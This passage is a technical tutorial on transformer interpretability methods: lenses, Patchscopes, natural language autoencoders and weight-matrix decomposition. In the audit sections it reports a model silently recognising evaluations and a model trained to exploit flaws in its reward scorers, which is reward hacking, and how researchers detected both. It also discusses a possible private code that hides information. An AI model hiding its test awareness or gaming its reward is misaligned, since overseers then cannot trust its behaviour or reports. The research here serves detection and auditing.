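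There is little evidence that transformers store features in such subsets. Reing and colleagues searched layer 10 of a RoBERTa model that classifies the emotion in a sentence and found subsets of up to four neurons. In 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, altering at least one of the subsets changed the classification. But altering single neurons had a different effect from altering the whole subset in only 0.96% of cases. In one of those cases, altering neuron 700 alone changed the predicted emotion, but altering it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

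## Reading activations as words

Zhou and colleagues multiplied each block's output by the unembedding to see which numbers the block made more likely. The same multiplication works on the whole residual stream and for every token in the vocabulary. A lens is any map from an activation inside the model to scores over the model's vocabulary, and its output is a ranked list of tokens.

Words are easier to read than principal components or frequencies, but readers are also more likely to believe them when they are wrong. A lens can produce a sensible word that the model has not yet computed at that layer, and methods that return whole sentences can describe things the activation doesn't contain.

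### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the residual-stream vector after an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,N(h_\ell),$$

where $N$ is the model's final normalisation. After a softmax, the result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining blocks added nothing.

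Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are $(1,0)$ for "Paris", $(0,1)$ for "London" and $(-1,0)$ for "cat". Without normalisation, the vector $(2,1)$ gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, and the softmax gives probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. Applying RMSNorm first shrinks the vector to about $(1.26, 0.63)$ and changes the probabilities to 62%, 33% and 5%, but their order stays the same.

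The method can work because much of what is in the residual stream at a late layer remains there at the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, on GPT-2, the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

### Where it fails

A model can use different directions at different depths. Suppose that in the toy model, an earlier layer holds the vector $(-1,2)$ and the later layers rotate it by 90 degrees into $(2,1)$. The model will output "Paris", but the logit lens gives the earlier vector scores of −1, 2 and 1, which puts "London" first with 71% and "Paris" last with 4%. By contrast, rotating the whole model, as SliceGPT does, would not change the lens's output.

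How much this matters depends on the model family. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that keeps the last transformer layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, so an analyst could easily mistake a copy of the input for a prediction.

The logit lens can also favour some tokens over others regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts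 them. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model differ from those of the 12-billion-parameter one by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues object to reading the predictions from successive layers as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in, because the direction in which a rational belief will change shouldn't be predictable. If the lens underrates a word at nearly every layer until the last, the word's probability will rise later largely regardless of the text.

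### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, and apply them before the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the toy example, $A_\ell$ can turn $(-1,2)$ back into $(2,1)$. The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later blocks add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, averaged over ordinary text. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens.

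The tuned lens's matrix for each layer has about 17 million entries when the residual stream is 4,096 wide. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a separate unembedding for each layer would have about a billion entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that separate unembeddings trained more slowly and were often less accurate in the end. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so an analyst may not need to train a new lens after fine-tuning.

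A trained map can add computation of its own as well as change coordinates. If an activation contains "capital" and "France" but not yet "Paris", the map may learn to produce "Paris" from the other two. Belrose and colleagues argue that their training target guards against added information. The lens learns to match the model's own predictions instead of the true next tokens, so it gains nothing from information the model lacks. But this argument doesn't rule out a lens that computes an answer at an earlier layer than the model does. A lens that reaches the final answer ten layers early scores better on this target than one that correctly shows an intermediate step.

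They also tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens's output, then removed them from the running model. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. So the lens depends on directions the model uses, but it may still skip some of the model's intermediate steps.

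### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also uses one matrix per layer but derives it from the model without training. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It starts from the effect of a small change. If an analyst adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final vector at a position $t'$ changes by approximately

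$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. In a single prompt, it reflects the particular use the model makes of a concept. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", pushing the stream towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. In most other texts it would make "spider" or a related word more likely. The J-lens keeps what is common to many contexts by averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts:

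$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

In the toy model, $J_\ell$ is the 90-degree rotation that the later layers perform, so the J-lens ranks "Paris" first. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average includes later positions, so a word can rank high at one token even if the model won't output it until several tokens later.

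The tuned lens can use anything in the activation that helps predict the next token, whether or not later layers use it, while the J-lens counts only what changes the final vector. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the output instead of that step, and they considered it less useful for this purpose than even the logit lens. The logit lens and the J-lens agreed closely in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the J-lens found readable content where the logit lens did not.

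Computing the J-lens matrices takes little text but many backward passes. Ordinary backpropagation needs one pass per prompt for each coordinate of the final vector, or about four million passes for 1,000 prompts and a model 4,096 wide. The same passes cover every layer. Once the matrices are computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Each token has its own direction at layer $\ell$, the corresponding row of $W_UJ_\ell$. This allows a direct test of a reading. Let $V$ have the directions for "spider" and "ant" as its two columns. The analyst computes the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), exchanges the two coordinates to get $c'$, and replaces the activation with

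$$h + V(c'-c).$$

The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two directions unchanged. In the prompt about webs, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative produced the answer matching the alternative in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

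Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model uses "spider" before it has the answer. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

J-lens directions account for little of the variance in activations. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation by a sum of a small number of these directions with positive coefficients. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and together they explained no more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

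For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure dropped to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values. PCA ranks directions by variance, so on the same activations it would probably not have put these J-lens directions near the top.

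### Words the model doesn't use, and steps without words

A word in the J-lens's output doesn't show that the model uses the concept for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped that language's direction for another's. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

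A word's absence from the J-lens also doesn't prove that the model isn't using the concept. To break lines at the right width, the model must keep track of how many characters a line has. When it continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count in both cases, but the count was in a form the J-lens could read only in the second case.

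J-lens readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens causes this. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token. Even in the layers between, some lists make no sense to a human reader. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes more than one token, such as "prompt injection", so an analyst has to notice that separate entries belong together.

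People can also read too much into a readable word. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared among the J-lens's top five words in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the base version of the model, the figures were 30% and 17%. They tentatively suggest that the model registers its own failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce the words, which is the simpler explanation.

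### Patchscopes

A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, but a sentence could. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, a method for getting the model itself to write that sentence. The analyst patches an activation from one run into a second run, whose prompt asks for an interpretation. For example, the second prompt might be "Describe x:", with the activation for "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower sentence inserted at "x". The analyst reads the model's continuation as a description of the activation.

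This method requires no training, but the second run does its own computation. If the continuation mentions that the tower is made of iron, the fact may have been in the activation, or the model may have recalled it from the name alone during the second run. The tuned lens has the same problem to a lesser degree, because one matrix can add far less than many layers of a language model can. Repeating the second run with an unrelated activation would show how much of the text comes from the prompt, but not how much the model has recalled.

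A model may also be unable to read an activation in its new place. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an untrained copy of a model wrote nonsense when they replaced a token's embedding with an activation from a later layer.

Training the model that reads the activations helps. Activation oracles are models fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, using examples where the researchers know the answer from the original prompt. But the wording of a question can suggest an answer, and in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewording shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% either way. One oracle made up an explanation about making brand names memorable when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks.

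### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, also from Anthropic, avoid both questions and labelled answers. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that a piece of text takes the place of the list of active features. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original:

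$$\min\ \mathbb E\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Record a batch of activations from that layer on ordinary text, and scale each to length 1.
2. Insert each activation into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a token's embedding, and sample explanations.
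3. Have the reconstructor read each explanation and predict the activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations with a small error.

The verbaliser has to be trained with reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, which ordinary gradients can't pass through. A further penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start of training.

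The objective does not require the text to be readable or even true. In early experiments, some runs ended in garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbaliser thus first learned to describe activations from another model's guesses, which were based on the passage alone. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It also makes an explanation's resemblance to a train of thought poor evidence of its accuracy.

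The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning. The J-lens directions hold only a small share of the variance, so even a reconstruction that explains 80% could leave out something the model's answer depends on.

### Checking the explanations

The verbaliser and the reconstructor might develop a private code, in which punctuation or word order carries information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The share of variance explained dropped only slightly, so most of the information must be in the text's ordinary meaning.

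But the explanations often got details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False claims about the input remained about equally common throughout training. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These tests cover only claims about the input text, which a reader can verify, so they don't establish how often claims about the model's reasoning are right.

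Researchers can test an explanation causally by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

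A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that didn't mention the answer. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public interface to the same model.

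Safety audits provide other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had a translated prompt but an untranslated answer. They found such examples in the data. This is good evidence that the explanations can suggest a correct hypothesis, because the confirmation didn't depend on the autoencoder.

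The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. The rate of flagged responses exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested in its output. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. These comparisons support using the rate to rank tests, but not to estimate how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

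In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned of these flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford study. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without searching the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help agents find it.

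But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study and might have written about it from memory. Text from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring systems, but text from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't. If the text came from memory alone, the layer shouldn't have mattered, so the activations probably contributed to it.

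### Cost and evidence compared

| Method | Preparation | Data | Evidence that readings are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | Exact at the last layer; strongly biased or unreadable in earlier layers of some families |
| Tuned lens | 250 training steps per layer | About 66 million tokens of unlabelled text | Directions that affect the lens tend to affect the model, but readings can skip steps |
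| J-lens | Backpropagation, no training | 1,000 prompts | Swaps gave the predicted answer in 54% to 70% of two-step questions |
| Patchscopes | None | A prompt that asks for the interpretation | Fluent text is not enough; each reading needs its own check |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models to train | A large body of text, plus written summaries for the first stage | Edited explanations can change behaviour, but specific details are often false |

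For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Using the result also takes a lot of compute, since explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about five million tokens. Analysts therefore have to choose which positions to read.

Most of the evidence for the J-lens and for natural language autoencoders comes from Anthropic's own tests on its closed models. For open models, Anthropic has released code for training the autoencoders and several trained autoencoders, and the website Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readings.

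On an open model, an analyst can run the swap test with the logit lens, the tuned lens or the J-lens. Ignoring normalisation, a token's direction is its row of $W_U$ for the logit lens, $W_UA_\ell$ for the tuned lens and $W_UJ_\ell$ for the J-lens. Running the same swap with all three on the same questions would show which lens's directions change the answers as predicted.

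## Decomposing the weight matrices

For the logit lens, a token's direction is its row of the unembedding, so an analyst can look it up without running the model. Most other weight matrices don't connect directly to tokens, but products of them do. Findings from such a product hold for every input. But the product doesn't show which inputs a component receives, so a striking pattern in the weights may never affect how the model processes real text.

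### Why the products matter

A head's queries, keys and values have only $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers each, fewer than the $d$ numbers of a stream vector. Before scaling, the head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_i\cdot k_j = (W_Qx_i)^\top (W_Kx_j) = x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j ,$$

and its output is

$$W_O\sum_j A_{ij}W_Vx_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j .$$

An attention head's four weight matrices affect the rest of the model only through two products, the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the OV matrix $W_OW_V$. Both are $d\times d$, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$.

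The separate matrices are partly arbitrary. Let $R$ be any invertible $d_{\text{head}}\times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix, and replace $W_V$ by $RW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_OR^{-1}$. The product is still

$$W_OR^{-1}\,RW_V = W_OW_V .$$

For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $W_K$ by $RW_K$ and $W_Q$ by $(R^{-1})^\top W_Q$ preserves the QK matrix. $W_V$ and $W_O$ can also be changed together without affecting what the head does, most simply by doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$, so little can be learned about the head from a list of the largest entries in $W_V$. These changes of basis affect only one head's matrices, whereas rotating the residual stream requires changing matrices throughout the model.

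### Rotary encoding and shared keys and values

Rotary position encoding puts a rotation between the two halves of the QK matrix. With $\Theta_p$ as the rotation for position $p$, the score becomes

$$(\Theta_iW_Qx_i)^\top(\Theta_jW_Kx_j) = x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top\,\Theta_{j-i}\,W_K\,x_j .$$

With rotary encoding, the QK matrix depends on the distance between tokens. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is exact only when a token attends to itself, so an analyst should compute the QK matrix at several distances. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of coordinates at a different speed. The change of basis $R$ has to commute with all these rotations, so it can only rotate and scale within each pair, which makes the pairs themselves meaningful. Rotary encoding does not affect the OV matrix.

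When several heads share keys and values, each still has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so the analyst can form the QK and OV matrices for every head. However, all the OV matrices in a group contain the same $W_V$, so the heads read the same information from the residual stream and differ only in which positions they attend to and what they write.

### Tables of tokens

In the first layer, $x$ is a token's embedding (leaving aside normalisation and position). Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding matrices then turns the two products into tables with an entry for every pair of tokens:

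$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_KW_E \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_UW_OW_VW_E .$$

An attention head's query-key (QK) table gives the score for one token attending to another. Its output-value (OV) table shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but an analyst can compute one column at a time.

Elhage and colleagues read such tables for one-layer models without MLP blocks and could predict a kind of error from them. For example, a head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV table makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on which word attends to it. They often found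 such errors in the weights.

Entries in different rows of the QK table are not directly comparable. The softmax works on each query separately, so adding a constant to all of one query's scores does not change that query's attention weights.

### A test for copying

A head that copies makes an attended token more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues look for this in the eigenvalues of the OV table $M = W_UW_OW_VW_E$. If

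$$Mv = \lambda v$$

with $\lambda$ positive, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises its own score. For example, $v$ might be positive for plural words and negative for singular ones, in which case plurals promote plurals and singulars promote singulars.

The analyst never has to build the full table. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of $W_VW_EW_UW_O$, which is only $64\times64$ for a head of width 64. A convenient summary is

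$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix, where positive and negative values balance and many are complex. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by the eigenvalue test, and this agreed with a manual reading of their tables.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token promotes itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

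$$M = \begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers its own score by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so the test measures copying on average. Elhage and colleagues suggest checking the diagonal, or counting how often attending to a token raises its own score more than any other token's. They also found heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of a particular word, so counting tokens this way would miss some copying.

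### Singular value decomposition

A singular value decomposition (SVD) works on any matrix, including those in MLP blocks. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0 .$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies this by the gain $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

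In the toy model with "Paris" at $(1,0)$, "London" at $(0,1)$ and "cat" at $(-1,0)$ in the unembedding, suppose that the embedding of "France" is $(0,1)$ and a head's OV matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part has a gain of 3, reads the direction $v_1 = (0,1)$ and writes the direction $u_1 = (1,0)$. Multiplying $v_1$ by the embeddings gives "France" a high score, and multiplying $u_1$ by the unembedding ranks "Paris" first and "cat" last. When the head attends to "France", it therefore raises the score of "Paris". Reversing the signs of both $u_1$ and $v_1$ gives an equally valid decomposition, so the analyst has to read both ends of each word list and pair the ends that have the same sign.

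Millidge and Black (2022) had a language model interpret the vocabulary projections of singular vectors from attention heads and MLP matrices. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) object that word lists for the output direction alone omit half of what the matrix does. They argue that the analyst needs the mapping from inputs to outputs to say what a head does.

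An MLP block is harder to decompose because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices. The SVD of $W_1$ gives directions that the block reads from the residual stream, and the SVD of $W_2$ gives directions that it writes. But the singular vectors on the neuron side of each matrix are mixtures of neurons, and the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Decomposing the product $W_2W_1$ would ignore the nonlinearity. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats each singular direction as a detector of input patterns coupled to an output vector, and adds a measure of the direction's causal contribution to the model's predictions. On GPT-2 models, it found the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse autoencoder or similar network.

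SVD can also separate computations that share a head. *Beyond Components* applies it to heads and MLP blocks and reports several independent computations within a single head or block. But the individual directions are reliable only if their gains clearly differ. If $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$, rotating $u_1,u_2$ and $v_1,v_2$ by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged, so each direction SVD returns may be an arbitrary blend of two. Like PCA, SVD returns only perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the matrix's rank.

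### Describing heads automatically

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, works directly on the OV table, without the SVD. To find heads that map countries to capitals, it scores each head on known pairs such as France and Paris. The score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the head's top $k$ outputs for the first, with $k$ usually 10, or 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. They tested 20 relations in six models.

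They then compared the scores with what the heads wrote to the residual stream on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but 0.45 for the location of a work and 0.36 for the last letter of a word.

To test whether Pythia 12B relies on the highest-scoring heads for each relation, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of up to 150 of them to zero and compared the results with zeroing the same number of random heads. The table gives the share of correct answers.

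| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Removing the capital heads was selective, leaving accuracy on other tasks at about 90%. Removing the comparative heads was less selective and lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models, but for nine of 11 relations they exceeded both the random and the other-task baselines.

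MAPS can also describe a head without a list of relations. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most relative to their original length, lists the top five outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o for a pattern. An earlier approach by Dar and colleagues took the largest entries in the whole table, which favours tokens with long embeddings and may cover only a few inputs. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head turned days into months, months into years and years into decades. In 80% of the cases that people checked, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed, so the 62% is an estimate.

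The proportion was 60% to 96% in middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. Early heads may write information that later layers must process before it resembles any output word. The tables also can't represent operations on positions or idioms. In the Llama models, heads that share keys and values often had the same relation or opposite ones, where one head promoted what another suppressed.

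### What a random matrix would give

Every matrix has a largest singular value, even one full of random numbers. Before interpreting it, an analyst needs to know how large it would be by chance. If the entries of an $m\times n$ matrix, with $m\le n$, are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then for large matrices nearly all the singular values lie between

$$s\sqrt n\,\Big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt n\,\Big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\Big).$$

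The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limits between which nearly all singular values of a large random matrix fall. For a square matrix with an entry variance of $1/n$, the limits are 0 and 2. A singular value of 6 is therefore clear evidence of learning, but a value of 1.5 is not enough by itself, because noise produces many values of that size. For a $1{,}024\times4{,}096$ matrix with variance $1/4{,}096$, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5, so a value of 0.1 would also be suspicious.

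A real pattern can fail to produce a singular value outside these limits. Suppose training adds a rank-one pattern $\theta uv^\top$ to the square noise matrix, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and $\theta$ is the pattern's strength. In large matrices, this produces a separate singular value only if $\theta$ is greater than 1, and that value is then $\theta+1/\theta$. A pattern of strength 1.5 produces a singular value of about 2.17, and the measured singular vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.75 to the true direction. A singular value of 6 implies a strength of about 5.8 and a similarity of 0.99.

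The limits need adjusting for an OV matrix because it is a product of two matrices. With a head width of 64, a residual stream width of 1,024 and an entry variance of 1/1,024, random $W_O$ and $W_V$ each have singular values between 0.75 and 1.25. Their product can't have a singular value above about 1.56, so a value of 1.9 would already stand out. The easiest way to get a baseline is to multiply random matrices of the same shapes and compute the singular values of the product.

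### Small singular values

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this law. The query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the upper limit, while the attention output matrices were mostly close to random. In Pythia's MLP blocks, some singular values were also below the lower limit. Singular vectors whose values fell outside the limits, at either end, tended to align with principal components of the activations, while the others mostly didn't.

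An attention head can have structure even if its output matrix $W_O$ is nearly random. If the singular values of $W_O$ are between 0.75 and 1.25, the OV matrix keeps most of the structure in $W_V$. A change of basis inside the head can also shift magnitude between $W_V$ and $W_O$ without changing their product, so the spectrum of the product is stronger evidence about the head than the spectra of the separate matrices.

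To test whether the model needs its small singular values, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and set one group at a time to zero. In Pythia, removing the largest tenth always badly damaged the model. For the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a group from the middle.

*Small Singular Values Matter* also describes fine-tuning BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed on whether small singular values matter. The paper's final version reports that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

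Staats and colleagues point out that a non-square matrix starts training with all its singular values well above zero, so it can learn by shrinking a singular value as well as by enlarging one. A small singular value can also have a large effect if the input has a large component along its direction. Each singular direction adds $\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)u_i$ to the output, so a direction with $\sigma_i = 0.3$ and $v_i\cdot x = 50$ contributes 15, while one with $\sigma_i = 3$ and $v_i\cdot x = 1$ contributes 3. An analyst who reads only the top few singular directions would miss the larger contribution.

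### Weights don't show the inputs

The term $v_i\cdot x$ depends on an activation, so the weights don't determine it. An OV matrix may map "France" to "Paris" perfectly in a head that never attends to a country when the model needs a capital. Beyond the heads in earlier accounts of how GPT-2 small performs particular tasks, MAPS found 25 others that copy names, suppress names, or map countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may work on related tasks, but the weights alone can't show when they do.

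The problem grows with depth, because later heads read a stream that earlier blocks have changed. Multiplying a later head's OV matrix by $W_E$ assumes that the head reads plain token embeddings. An analyst can instead multiply the later head's input matrix by an earlier head's $W_O$ to get what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. A large product means that the later head can read what the earlier head writes, but the earlier head may not write anything there on ordinary text. A small weight doesn't show that a function is missing, since another head may already perform it.

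Recorded activations fill this gap. For example, the analyst can rank singular directions by the typical size of $\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$ over a sample of text instead of by $\sigma_i$ alone.

### Fitting a matrix to each layer

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, apply SVD to what a layer does on real text. They record the activations at two neighbouring layers, centre them to get tables $\tilde H_\ell$ and $\tilde H_{\ell+1}$ with one row per token, and compute the matrix that best predicts the second from the first:

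$$T_\ell = \tilde H_\ell^{+}\,\tilde H_{\ell+1},$$

where $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. Six numbers then summarise the layer. Five describe how evenly the singular values of $T_\ell$ are spread, and the sixth gives the share of the output that the linear fit misses. This takes no labels or gradient training, but the model has to process text, here 2,000 sequences from Wikipedia.

In three decoders (GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model), the effective rank dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. In RoBERTa, an encoder, it stayed high throughout. Fu and colleagues conclude that decoders compress information to predict the next token, while encoders preserve it for later use. The comparison includes only one encoder, so it is weak evidence for a general difference between the two types.

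The drop in effective rank also needs careful interpretation. Effective rank here is the number of singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest, so a single very large one is enough to lower it. The fit can produce such values from noise in directions where the activations hardly vary. In a second analysis that allowed for nonlinear maps, nonlinearity was strongest in the same middle layers, so a linear summary is least complete there. CAST describes the overall shape of a layer's transformation but doesn't identify what any direction represents.

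### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also uses data, but it splits the model's own weights into parts. Like SVD, the recent versions write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W_\ell \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top ,$$

but the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. This leaves room for features in superposition. Training chooses pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

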